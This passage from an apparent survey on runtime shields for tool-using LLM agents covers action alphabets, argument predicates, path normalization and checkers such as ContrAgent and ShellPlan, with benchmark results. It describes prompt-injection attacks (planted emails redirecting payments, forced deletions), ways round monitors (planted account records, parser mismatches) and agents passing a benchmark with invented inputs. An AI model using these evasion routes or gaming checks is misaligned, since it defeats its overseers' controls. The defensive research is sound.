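A label can also have the value "unsure". The monitor could then block private data from reaching any tool that writes externally, and ask the user when the data's privacy label is "unsure".

These labels divide emails by where their content came from, whereas rule A divides them by recipient. To apply the labels, the monitor must determine which data influenced a message. This is difficult because tool outputs enter the model's context, where they can affect everything the model writes later. The simplest safe approach is to treat every message after a private read as private, as rule A's exposed state does.

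The work is a proposal, supported by a small formal model in Alloy, a language for logical specifications whose analyzer searches all runs up to a fixed length. Without the policies, the analyzer quickly found a run that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and harmless runs, such as moving an event and notifying the participants, remained possible. This supports the claim that the policies allow useful work. The model did not test whether real servers would supply correct labels, and a policy engine that intercepts real calls was still planned. Doshi and colleagues expect that a company can trust the labels on its own tools. For tools from an open market, they suggest trusted vendors or certification.

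### Analysis of the tool's code

Reading a tool's code reduces the need to trust its author. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to trace how data move through an agent's tools. A language model answers only the questions that require understanding purpose, and it cannot overrule a fact established from the code. For instance, it may raise a data channel's initial secrecy level but never lower it, so its errors in setting that level can only make the analysis stricter.

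The method can also find effects that no single tool has. In one example, get_news stores an access token in memory that it shares with other tools, and sync_prefs later sends all of that memory to a preferences server. Each tool looks harmless, but together they leak the token. A shield for this agent would need a state bit for "shared memory holds a secret", and nobody would learn that from the two tools' descriptions.

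On 24 agents that people had labeled by hand, the analysis reached an average F1 score of 98.3 percent, a measure that combines missed properties and false alarms. That is very good for finding problems before deployment, but it does not prove that the analysis catches every effect, and one missed effect can make a shield unsound. The system marks code it cannot resolve as unknown, and a shield can give calls to that code the most restrictive letter. The system cannot analyze self-modifying, obfuscated or remote code. The exclusion of remote code is a large gap, because in August 2026 Afsar counted 12,004 of the registry's 24,135 servers as available only remotely, and a client cannot directly inspect the code they run.

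*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran, 2026) adds evidence from running tools, including records of their requests to the operating system and trial runs in simulated surroundings. These tests reveal effects that occur during the runs, but they cannot rule out an upload that happens only under conditions the tests never created, so Ravindran also analyzes source code.

### Rules drafted from written policies

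Companies often have rules in a policy document, and a language model can translate them into checks. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often these translations are defective. As written, 29 of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of the 53 for a retailer could not work. In one case, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked all tools until authentication, including the two that perform it. Other rules referred to arguments that their tools do not have.

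Simple comparisons with the tool schemas revealed these defects. Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules on recorded conversations to find any that blocked legitimate work. With the remaining rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer.

However, both kinds of test mainly find rules that are broken or too strict. A rule that is too weak can pass because it doesn't block anything it should allow. In a separate test with simulated attacks, an unwanted calendar entry got through because the drafted rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from. A person still has to compare the drafted rules with the policy and confirm that they match.

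Some policies are not precise enough to translate at all. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no policy, 19 gave only broad goals such as refusing "unsafe" requests, and 7 had rules specific enough to verify. (The other five were unclear.) The researchers then examined the policies of three agents and asked which rules ordinary program code could enforce:

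| Agent | Rules examined | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74 percent) |

The remaining rules concerned tone and style, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense, such as what counts as an explicit request for compensation. Some become enforceable if a company accepts a stricter or looser wording. The 74 percent is not a reliable estimate of the general rate, because the sample covers three agents, the researchers classified the rules themselves, and a language model wrote the medical policy. An automated version of STPA contributed to that policy. It produced 5,138 candidate requirements, far more than the team could examine, so they sampled 4 percent.

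Only 5 of the 93 enforceable rules needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking. The others needed only a check on the single call, a fixed confirmation step or a fixed reply. A synthesized shield is worth the effort for those rules only if they interact. In the experiments, the checks did not reduce the agents' task success. With GPT-5, the in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59 to 72 percent, probably because an error message let the model try something else.

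The study also shows that a schema may omit much of what a rule needs. To check that a customer owns a ticket, the researchers had to add a user_id argument to cancel_ticket, and 6 of the airline's 16 tools needed such additions. But the model fills in these arguments, so their values are weak evidence. Yao and colleagues tested a deletion tool that required confirm=true. When planted text told models to delete a record but didn't mention this argument, the models still supplied it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

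### Three alphabets for one tool

Suppose the office assistant gets send_email from an outside supplier. An honest supplier would set readOnlyHint to false and openWorldHint to true. Since these hints are the same for every call, every call maps to a single letter, send, which must count as an email to an outsider under rule A. A tool without annotations would get the same letter.

An engineer might specify in a contract that the tool delivers `body` to the address in `to` and to nobody else. This contract and a list of the company's domains give the two letters, send-inside and send-outside.

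Now suppose an analyst reads the code and finds that it blind-copies every message to an outside archive address. Every call then reaches an outsider, so only send-outside remains.

| Source | Letters | Email to a colleague after a private read |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | send | blocked |
| Engineer's contract | send-inside, send-outside | permitted |
| Code with the blind copy | send-outside | blocked |

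The shield built from the contract is the most useful but also the only unsafe one. The single letter from the annotations is safe because it doesn't depend on any assumption about where a message does not go. The letter send-inside depends on the assumption that no call behind it reaches an outsider. In general, a designer who splits off a letter so that the shield can permit more relies on some effect being absent, which is what descriptions and test runs are worst at establishing.

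Write E(c) for the real effects of a call c, and D(c) for the effects that the designer has attributed to it. Every shield inherits the assumption that

E(c) ⊆ D(c) for every call c that it permits.

Shi and colleagues define an undeclared side effect as a failure of this kind of inclusion. Zhou and Zhang state a similar condition for a whole system, which is that the policy must permit every effect that the system's credentials and checks allow. Solving the game cannot establish the assumption, because the game contains only the attributed effects. If a tool changes after its review, the assumption can become false.

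Confinement can enforce part of it. If the tool's process can connect only to the company's mail server, a hidden upload to another address fails, whatever the supplier wrote in the description. Confinement would not stop the blind copy, because it goes through the mail server connection that the tool needs.

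## What is lost when calls are grouped by tool name and schema

Even a designer who knows what every tool does can choose a poor alphabet. The simplest alphabet has one letter per tool, so the office assistant's letters are `read_file`, `send_email` and `transfer`. A schema check can reject malformed calls before they reach the shield. This abstraction is easy to build because nobody has to analyze the arguments, but it often gives two calls the same letter when only one of them breaks a rule.

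A schema check catches only some harmful calls. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) placed a rule checker between small language models and the tools of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service jobs. Of the 1,702 calls that the checker stopped, only 551 failed to fit the tool interface, while 338 would have made changes that the customer had not confirmed and 268 concerned somebody else's records.

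The table gives pairs of calls with the same letter. The row on origin assumes an extra rule that the assistant pays only accounts that the user named or the company's ledger lists.

| Difference | Harmless call | Harmful call | Missing information | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument value | after a private read, an email to a colleague | the same email to a client | whether the address is inside the company | letter |
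| Two names for one resource | after transfer("bob", 60), transfer("carol", 60) | transfer("robert", 60), if "robert" also means Bob's account | which account each name means | letter |
| Origin of the data | a transfer to an account from the ledger | a transfer to an account found only in an incoming email | where the account number came from | known numbers in the state, the payee in the letter |
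| History | an email to a client before any private read | the same email after one | whether a private read has happened | state |
| Sum of small steps | the second transfer("bob", 40) | the third transfer("bob", 40) | the amount and Bob's total so far | amount and payee in the letter, total in the state |

A letter can carry any difference that the call itself shows. The state has to carry the rest.

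### Values and names

A type check accepts every value of the right type. In one test by Anand and colleagues, a user asked for business class on a short flight, which the company's travel manual allows only for an urgent reason. Progent, a system in which a language model writes rules for tool calls, had produced the rule that `travel_class` must be economy, business or first, so it allowed the forbidden request. A correct check needs the letter to include the travel class and the state to record whether the user gave an urgent reason.

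Dropping an argument can also make a shield too strict. The same manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights on routes under 500 km. If the shield did not record the route, checking Toronto–Chicago would allow the agent to book Toronto–Montreal without checking its distance, and finding one short route would block flights on all other routes.

An evaluator that ignores arguments cannot detect such errors. SOP-Bench tests whether agents follow written procedures. In one procedure, the agent looks up facts such as a patient's insurance status and passes them to a tool called registerPatient. Anand and colleagues found that the benchmark's version of this tool ignores its inputs and returns the stored correct answer, while the scorer checks only outputs. An agent could therefore pass with invented inputs. Inputs did not match the lookups in 68 percent of the runs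 scored as successes for the model Qwen3 and 48 percent of those for Llama 3.1. When a shield compared the inputs with the lookups, no successful run contained a mismatch.

When a resource has several names, the labeler has to map them all to the same identity before the shield compares them. Anand and colleagues remove surrounding spaces and ignore capitals, which matches "Bob " with "bob" but not with "robert" or an account number. To match those, the labeler needs the payment system's directory. If somebody can redirect a name to a different account, the application should pay the account the labeler found instead of looking up the name again.

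### Origin, history and sums

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, get past transactions, send money. In the harmless run, the payee's account number appears among the past transactions, while in the other it appears only in an email that tells the agent to pay. Distinguishing the two payments requires storing the account numbers from earlier lookups. A labeler could keep that list and use it to choose between the letters `pay-known` and `pay-unknown`, but the list would then be unavailable for planning ahead in the game, as with the running totals for rule B.

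Origin matters in many of the attacks in *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that plants attackers' instructions in the material an agent reads. According to Yu and colleagues, seven of the nine attack goals in its banking tests depend on whether the user named the target. Their unprotected agent carried out 46.5 percent of the banking attacks. Progent, which derives its rules from the user's request, reduced this to 5.6 percent. In all sixteen attacks that still succeeded, the user's request named no account, as in "pay the bill, like last month", so Progent had no value to check the payee against.

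No attack reached its goal against a gate that accepted only payees named by the user or listed in the transaction history. But the gate also blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, it allowed the agent to send the attacker's payment to a previous payee.

As under rule A, harm can depend on history. *STAC* (2025) collects 483 attacks in which each call looks harmless and only the sequence does harm. On average, 91.2 percent of these attacks succeeded. A shield can track such sequences in its state, but it can't distinguish calls that share a letter. With one letter per tool, it can record that the assistant has read some file, but not whether the file was private.

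The shield must also record actions that it would never block. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tests a checker that lets an agent read the user's own data without an audit, because a planted instruction to read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. This avoids many false alarms, but a shield for rule A still has to record each read.

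History also includes elapsed time. Kekatos and colleagues wrote example logs for a policy that allows an export only within 24 hours of consent. The same export complies at 12 hours after consent but violates the policy at 48 hours, so a shield for this policy needs a clock in its state.

A shield that limits a sum has to count transfers whose outcome is still unknown. If the bank's server stops responding during transfer("bob", 60), a shield that counts only confirmed payments would permit a retry, and Bob might receive 120. The checker of Sankar and colleagues therefore records each call before it runs and keeps counting it against any quota while its outcome is unknown. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, similarly reserves the most that an operation could use and releases the reservation if it is certain that the operation never started.

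### Evidence from recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues measured how much a checker can detect when it has only tool names. Without running any agents, they replayed 6,803 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o and all 483 STAC chains through MonPoly, a program that checks event logs against temporal-logic formulas. Five general rules required prior approval for five kinds of action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. The study classified each tool by keywords in its name, so this part of it comes close to using one letter per tool.

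The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8 percent of the STAC chains. They also flagged 29.3 percent of the 123 AgentDojo runs without an attack. In AgentDojo, the user speaks only once, at the start, so the runs contain no approvals and every risky action counted as unapproved. A list of risky tool names would have given the same results. In banking, where both attackers and customers move money, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of runs without an attack.

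Tool names also did not reliably indicate what a tool does. The keyword "ack", meant for acknowledgments, matched invite_user_to_slack and remove_user_from_slack. In an early version of the study, 595 calls to these tools counted as approvals and suppressed every later rule in the same run.

The researchers then took the rule about moving money in the banking tests and varied what the trace recorded:

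| Information in the trace | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged attacks that escape after one planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | not applicable |
| Also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Also a trustworthy origin for the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Also approvals | no approvals in 1,545 runs | | |
| Also times and system state | no timestamps in 1,545 runs | | |

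Once the trace included recipients, the rule could clear payments to accounts that had appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier data. This cut false alarms by almost half, but the rule missed some more attacks. Clearing these payments also created a new weakness, because an attacker could plant a line that looked like an account record. The researchers closed this gap, for the attacks they tried, by trusting an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. Without planted lines, the rule gave identical results with and without this restriction, so an evaluation without an adversary would not have shown the difference.

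The harmless banking sample had only 25 runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, checking the payee removed 75 false alarms and added none. The missing approvals also reflect the attack benchmarks rather than agents in general. In τ-bench, a predecessor of τ²-bench in which the agent talks with a customer throughout, 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs contained an approval before a change.

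Grouping calls by tool name works better when the list of permitted tools changes with the task. Shavit had a language model list the tools that each user request needed, then replayed AgentDojo runs against the list. Attack success fell from 45.7 to 10.2 percent. It fell further to 5.5 percent with limits on arguments, and to 3.3 percent with a required order of calls. The list works because most attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. But *AgentDojo* reports that in 17 percent of test cases, the tools for the task are also enough to carry out the attack.

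Each extra check in Shavit's study also produced more false alarms. The share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged call rose from 16.2 percent with the list alone to 32.9 percent with limits on arguments and 40.4 percent with all three checks. The model inferred the permitted arguments and order from the request, often too narrowly, so the extra information helps a shield only if the rule that uses it is right. These results also come from an older agent. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of the planted instructions in 20 runs.

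### Facts in the database

Whether a call is allowed can depend on facts that appear neither in the call nor in the agent's earlier actions. For example, an airline's rules for cancelling a reservation can depend on the fare, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. In the airline part of τ²-bench, the cancellation call contains only a reservation number, and the tool carries out forbidden cancellations without an error. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78 percent of a small model's failures there left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

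GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent when four gates were added. Each gate is a short program that reads the tool name, the arguments and the current database before allowing a change. When the experiment was repeated with new random seeds, the rate rose from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. Most of the improvement came in tasks where a gate blocked at least one call. In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

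Reddy and colleagues compared the gates with no gates at all, so the gain does not directly measure the benefit of checking arguments and database state as well as tool names. But a gate with access only to the tool name would have had to refuse every cancellation or none. The quality of the rules also mattered, since the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain and all 161 of its refusals were correct, while 40 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals were wrong. The gates brought no improvement in a retail test where the tools already enforced the rules.

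A shield can use such facts if its labeler reads the database when a call arrives and labels the call with one of two letters, such as `cancel-allowed` and `cancel-forbidden`. The game then has to let the environment change a reservation's status between calls, because a flight may depart. The shield also has to block the call if the lookup fails. Reddy and colleagues' gates allow the call in that case, which avoids needless refusals but would make a shield unsound.

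### Blocking every doubtful letter

A defender of coarse letters could reply that the shield should simply block any letter that might stand for a harmful call. This is sound, but it leaves the office assistant very little:

| Rules in force | Letters that the shield permits |
|---|---|
| A | all three before the first read, then only `read_file` and `transfer` |
| A and B | `read_file`, and `send_email` until the first read |
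| A, B and C | only `read_file` |
| A, B, C and the service rule | none, because no shield exists |

Under this grouping, any file might be private, any transfer might exceed 100, and any email might send personal data to an outsider. With all three office rules in force, the assistant can read the quarterly report but cannot share its contents with anyone. If the service rule is added, the assistant has no safe action once a customer writes in, so even the start state is losing.

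A more precise schema helps a little. If the schema capped each amount at 100, the assistant could make one transfer but never a second, because the letter does not show whether the recipient is the same. The company could also replace `send_email` with two tools, one of which can reach only colleagues, so that the tool name shows the distinction. Splitting a tool this way works for a fixed difference between argument values, but it cannot separate the second transfer of 40 to Bob from the third, because the two calls are identical.

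Sankar and colleagues tested a similar policy on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in several industries. Their checker allowed agents to read customers' own records and public data, but not to change anything. It also blocked tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The loss on harmless tasks depends on what the job requires. In telecom, where these tasks rarely involve changes, success on them stayed at about 75 percent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

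## Sorting arguments into classes by parsing and typing

Since letters with only a tool name leave the assistant almost nothing it may do, a useful alphabet has to include information about the arguments. It gets this information from argument predicates, the yes-or-no tests on argument values. Once a designer has chosen n predicates p₁, …, pₙ, every value v has a row of answers

(p₁(v), …, pₙ(v)),

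and all values with the same row form one argument class. There are at most 2^n rows, so there are at most 2^n classes, even if the argument can be any string. The labeler runs n tests on the value in the current call and never has to list the members of a class. *Towards a Theory for Semantics and Expressiveness Analysis*, a work on access control, calls such combinations condition minterms and uses them to define what a policy means.

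If a rule refers to arguments only through the chosen predicates, two calls to the same tool with arguments in the same class are equivalent under that rule and can share a letter.

### Three predicates on a file path

Suppose the company's rules depend on whether a file lies under /reports, under /private or under /private/payroll. Three tests give eight rows, but only four can occur:

| Under /reports | Under /private | Under /private/payroll | Example |
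|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | /public/menu.txt |
| yes | no | no | /reports/q3.txt |
| no | yes | no | /private/notes.txt |
| no | yes | yes | /private/payroll/may.csv |

Two of the missing rows would need a file inside the payroll folder but outside /private, which contains that folder. The other two would need a file under both /reports and /private.

Leaving the empty classes in the alphabet could make the shield unsafe. Suppose one rule requires the assistant's next action to open a file under /reports, and another requires it to open one under /private. The assistant cannot comply with both. But if the alphabet has a letter for files under both folders, the game contains a move that satisfies both rules, and the state wrongly ends up in the winning region. This violates the fallback condition, since no real action stands behind the letter. (When the predicates come from a logical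 theory such as arithmetic, a solver can find the empty classes.)

A set of n predicates often produces far fewer than 2^n classes. Comparing an amount with k different limits gives only k + 1 classes, because an amount above 100 is also above 50. The numbers of letters for different tools are added rather than multiplied, since a call to send_email, for example, has no path to test. But twenty independent predicates on one argument would give more than a million classes.

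### From a string to the resource it reaches

The table classifies files, but the labeler receives a string, and many strings can lead to the same file. Normalization converts these strings to a single form before the tests run. It has to follow the rules of the system that will use the string. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) gives the example of the path a/../b, in which ".." means "go up one folder". Windows opens b, even if a does not exist. Unix systems enter a first, and if a is a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location), ".." may lead to a different folder from the one that contains a. A labeler that deletes "a/.." from the text can therefore assign the wrong class on Unix.

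Letter case and encodings cause similar problems. An accented letter such as é can be encoded as one character or two, and some file systems treat both spellings as the same name. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, moved a checker for agents' commands from Windows to Linux and found that one rule changed meaning. Windows ignores case in environment variable names and Linux does not, so the rule protected one folder on Windows and a different one, or none, on Linux.

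One can also normalize whole calls. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), which describes a company's product, reduces three versions of an email call to one form. The second version orders its fields differently from the first, and the third adds a space after the body and an empty field. The executor then accepts only an approval tied to that form. Removing the space is harmless in an email, but in a file name it could select a different file. A normalizer that changes a value is safe only if the tool receives the changed value or both values have the same effect.

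*AIRGuard* (2026) normalizes calls across tools by converting each one into a capability from a fixed vocabulary, a target, an expected effect and the resource that most directly prompted the call. Two email tools with different names can then share a capability. The target is still an unbounded value, so it needs its own argument classes.

Values that the parser cannot read need the most restrictive letter. In an early version of Jing's checker, a failed parse produced an empty list of targets, so no rule applied and the command passed. The repaired version refuses commands it cannot parse.

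### The moment of use

Even a correct class can become outdated. After a program checks that a path leads to a file under /reports, but before it opens the file, somebody may replace a folder on the path with a link to /private. Neil describes a remedy in the programming language Go. The program opens the permitted folder once and keeps a handle, which refers to the folder itself rather than its name. It then opens files through this handle, and the operation refuses any path that leads outside the folder. The protection does not cover mount points, which can make one folder appear inside another, because only an administrator can create them.

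Jing's checker follows links before it applies its rules. If an action needs approval, the approval works only once and covers the exact arguments, the file's identity on the disk and a fingerprint of its content. Of Jing's 65 test commands, 25 had a forbidden effect on the file system without the checker, and none did with it. All eight harmless commands still ran. Jing also made 50 deliberate changes to the rules to see whether the tests would reveal mistakes, and they caught 46. But Jing wrote the rules, the tests and the changes, so all three may overlook the same problems. The checker also covers only files, so it can miss an action that makes a network request.

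Hard links give one file several names, so a file can have one name under /reports and another under /private. If the predicates concern the file and not the name in the call, the table's row for files under both folders is possible after all, and its letter has to stay in the alphabet.

The gap between check and use can also occur between two tool calls, when an agent checks something with one tool and acts on the result with another. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses GPT-4o to identify such pairs of tools and fuses each pair into a single tool, so that no time passes between the check and the action. The shield then needs one letter for the fused action.

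Because links and names can change, the same call may belong to different classes at different times. The concrete action to label is therefore the call together with the resource it reaches.

### The Finite Action Calculus

An application can make labeling easier by restricting the form in which the model proposes actions. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, define a Finite Action Calculus with four parts:

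- A, a finite set of action types;
- T, a type system for their parameters;
- P, a set of policy predicates;
- σ, a function that takes an action type, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The context includes the user's identity, the session and the sensitivity labels on data. The example is a research assistant with six action types: Retrieve(query), ReadDoc(doc_id), Summarize(doc_id), WriteMemory(key, value, scope), SendEmail(to, subject, body) and Declassify(src, dst).

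The model proposes a typed action, and a policy checker computes σ. If the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter builds the actual tool call from the typed action, so the model never writes a raw call to a privileged tool. For example, hidden text in a retrieved document might cause the model to try to email a secret key to an attacker. The model can propose SendEmail, but σ returns "deny" because the policy forbids confidential content in an email unless a Declassify action came first.

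The accompanying theorem states that no sequence of model outputs can execute an action that is outside A or that σ denies, provided that σ is correctly implemented. This condition assumes that σ is deterministic, that every action passes through it, and that no language model takes part in the decision. Bhattarai and Vu also list the components that must be trusted: the parser, the policy engine, the data labeler, the adapters and the audit log. If an adapter turned SendEmail into a call that copied the message to an outsider, the executed action would differ from the one σ approved.

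The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, and it does not address whether σ denies the right actions. It is mainly useful for identifying the components that need verification. The calculus does not by itself supply the finite alphabet that a shield needs, because only the set of action types is finite, while the recipient and body of an email remain unbounded. A shield over A alone would have one letter per action type and would lose as much detail as one with a letter per tool. The designer gets a finer finite alphabet by combining each action type with the answers to the predicates in P. Computing a winning region over these letters would be a further step, because σ checks only the current action and could allow one that leaves no safe way to continue.

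Bhattarai and Vu report no experiments, but they propose targets, including no executed violations, fewer than 5 percent false refusals and a loss of less than 10 percent in task success. They respond to the objection that a finite calculus is too restrictive by arguing that a deployer can add any legitimate action to it, but not unbounded, free-form execution.

### ContrAgent

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, fix the vocabulary of predicates instead of actions. Their system, ContrAgent, has predicates for whether the agent calls a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, whether file paths lie within a given set and whether the caller holds a permission. Other predicates compare a number, such as an amount or a call count, with a limit. Each predicate must be a deterministic function of the current event, the session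 record and a fixed parameter.

A contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent, both written as temporal-logic formulas over these predicates. When the agent proposes a call, ContrAgent proceeds as follows:

1. It evaluates every predicate on the call, with the session's counters updated as if the call had gone ahead.
2. A finite automaton for each formula reads the resulting row of truth values and moves to its next state.
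3. If a formula can no longer be satisfied, ContrAgent by default blocks the call, restores the counters and returns a message that names the contract.

If a contract has V predicates, its automata read at most 2^V different letters, although calls can contain infinitely many values. Suppose a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after approval, the predicate "the agent calls refund" is true and "the amount is at most 42" is false. No later event can make the run satisfy the contract, so ContrAgent blocks the refund before it runs.

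The counters stay outside the automata. This keeps the automata finite but, as with the history-dependent map for rule B, makes running totals unavailable for planning ahead. (Comparing values across steps inside the automaton itself requires a machine with memory for data.)

ContrAgent also checks whether all its contracts can hold in the same run. A shield must meet a stronger requirement, that a safe continuation exists whatever the environment does. Rule A and the service rule pass ContrAgent's check because a run without private files or customer questions satisfies both. But only a synthesized shield would forbid the private read that can leave the agent unable to satisfy both rules.

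Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which covers seven areas of customer service and is unrelated to the similarly named benchmark with the faulty registerPatient tool. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Setting | Success on permitted tasks | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
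| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, safety fell from 94 to 45 percent under prompting but stayed at 98 percent under ContrAgent. ContrAgent's success on permitted tasks fell from 90 to 68 percent because the weaker model completed fewer tasks. SOPBench supplies its procedures as explicit constraints, which are easier to translate into contracts than an ordinary policy document.

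The contracts were less complete on recorded runs, catching 75.1 percent of 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs by various models. Replacing the most influential predicate's answers with the true ones raised this only to 75.4 percent. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts, so better parsing would not have helped much.

They also used recorded runs for the other three benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the contracts reduced the success rate of attacks on 22 models from 18.0 to 5.3 percent and blocked 0.8 percent of harmless tasks. Some of the targets this setup listed as legitimate came from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed monitor would not have. Contracts learned from recorded attacks reduced the rate to 1.7 percent, but were tested on those same attacks. Of the attacks missed without this learning, 82 percent involved no harmful tool call, for instance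 because the attacker only wanted a certain reply. In the other 18 percent, every argument had a legitimate value.

R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behavior, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent detected the unsafe records with an F1 score of 91.8 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for GPT-4o and about 89 percent for people. A language-model judge with a memory of past cases scored higher than ContrAgent. The unsafe records that ContrAgent missed were harmful because of their meaning rather than the calls they contained.

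The τ²-bench experiment tested whether agents that reached the right outcome had also followed the rules. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 completed between 25 and 60 percent of tasks in all four attempts, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. This was mostly due to a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times with no violation was 59, 26 and 19 percent in the three domains. The contracts covered 37 rules and omitted those that required facts from the database.

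### Arguments that are programs

A path names one file, whereas a shell command is a small program that can start several other programs, combine their outputs, write to files and use variables whose values depend on the machine. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will write to a file, so to be safe, a predicate such as "this command only reads" must reject some commands that do only read. Sorting commands by the program they start is too coarse for the same reason that sorting calls by tool name is.

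Database queries pose the same difficulty, but a tool can often avoid it by offering a fixed list of queries with gaps for values. Bhattarai and Vu point to parameterized queries, which send the query and its values to the database separately, so that a value cannot become part of the query. A letter then consists of the query's name and the argument classes of its values.

If the model has to write free-form commands, the checker must parse them. Jing's checker splits a command at semicolons and line breaks and checks each part separately, so a variable set in one part is unknown in the next. It classifies constructs it cannot fully enumerate, such as pipelines, as undecidable.

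In a coding agent, the checker usually parses the command and then passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again. The class the checker assigns is sound only if the shell parses the string the same way. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight coding agents and found mismatches in all of them between what the checker approved and what ran.

### ShellPlan

Li's remedy, ShellPlan, removes the second reading. It parses a restricted part of the shell language Bash once and then executes the result of that parse:

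1. A compiler turns the string into a typed plan, or refers the command to a human if it contains an unsupported construct. A plan is a tree of simple commands, each with a program, its arguments, any variable settings and any files for input or output. The commands can run in sequence, depend on one another's success or failure, or form a pipeline.
2. ShellPlan checks each simple command against the policy. It has specifications of the permitted options and arguments for 20 common utilities, including the search tool find and the version-control tool git, of which it covers six read-only subcommands. Any other use of these utilities goes to a human.
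3. The executor fills in variables and file patterns, checks the resulting arguments again and starts each program directly. It never passes the string to a shell.

The specifications matter as much as the single parse. An earlier prototype without them still allowed 32 of 55 test cases in which a permitted program had a forbidden effect.

Li proves that if compilation or the policy check fails, none of the string's commands runs. Li also proves that if the check succeeds, no part of the string reaches a shell, and every process that ShellPlan starts is either a checked command from the plan or one of a few fixed, read-only test commands.

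Under the second theorem, a plan that uses only specified utilities can start no unexpected programs and can write only to approved output files, apart from temporary files for sorting and routine updates to git's index. The theorem requires the machine's own programs, settings and environment variables to be trustworthy, so that an attacker controls only the project folder and the text that the agent reads. It also requires each utility to behave as its specification describes. Li tested part of this second assumption on 1,213 options and found no disagreement about whether an option takes a following value. An earlier round had found nine disagreements. Reviews of two earlier versions found 14 security flaws, and the final version still has one known gap in its protection of repository metadata.

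Neither theorem is enough for rule A. Li excludes confidentiality, so an approved command may read files outside the project folder. A shield for rule A would need a further predicate on every file a command reads. It would also have to update its state within the plan, since one command might read a private file and the next might send an email. The plan allows this because a shield can assign a letter to each simple command just before it starts. The commands in a pipeline run at the same time, so the pipeline needs one letter that covers them all.

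Li measured the cost with ten models, each of which attempted nine attack tasks and ten benign ones. Four of the benign tasks deliberately asked for syntax that ShellPlan does not support:

| Measure | Unguarded | Second model as judge | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, of 90 | 62 | 6 | 0 |
| Ordinary development tasks completed, of 60 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
| Tasks with unsupported syntax completed, of 40 | 40 | 37 | 25 |
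| All benign tasks completed, of 100 | 93 | 87 | 74 |
| Median checking time per task | none | 6,062 ms | 1.28 ms |

ShellPlan reduced task completion mostly among the weaker models. The six frontier models completed all 60 benign tasks without ShellPlan and 56 with it, while the four smaller models completed 33 of 40 without it and 18 with it. No human was available to approve the commands that ShellPlan referred, so the agents had to rewrite them or find another way, which the stronger models did better.

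In recorded work by coding agents, the share of steps ShellPlan admitted depended heavily on how each agent wrote its commands. ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps from the SWE-bench Verified collection, and all 343 gave exactly the same results as in Bash. It admitted none of 108 from a second collection, by the agent OpenHands, because every command began by changing the working folder. ShellPlan does not support this, since the meaning of each later relative path depends on the current folder. To admit such commands, it would have to track the folder as the plan runs.

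## When a finite partition of values loses nothing

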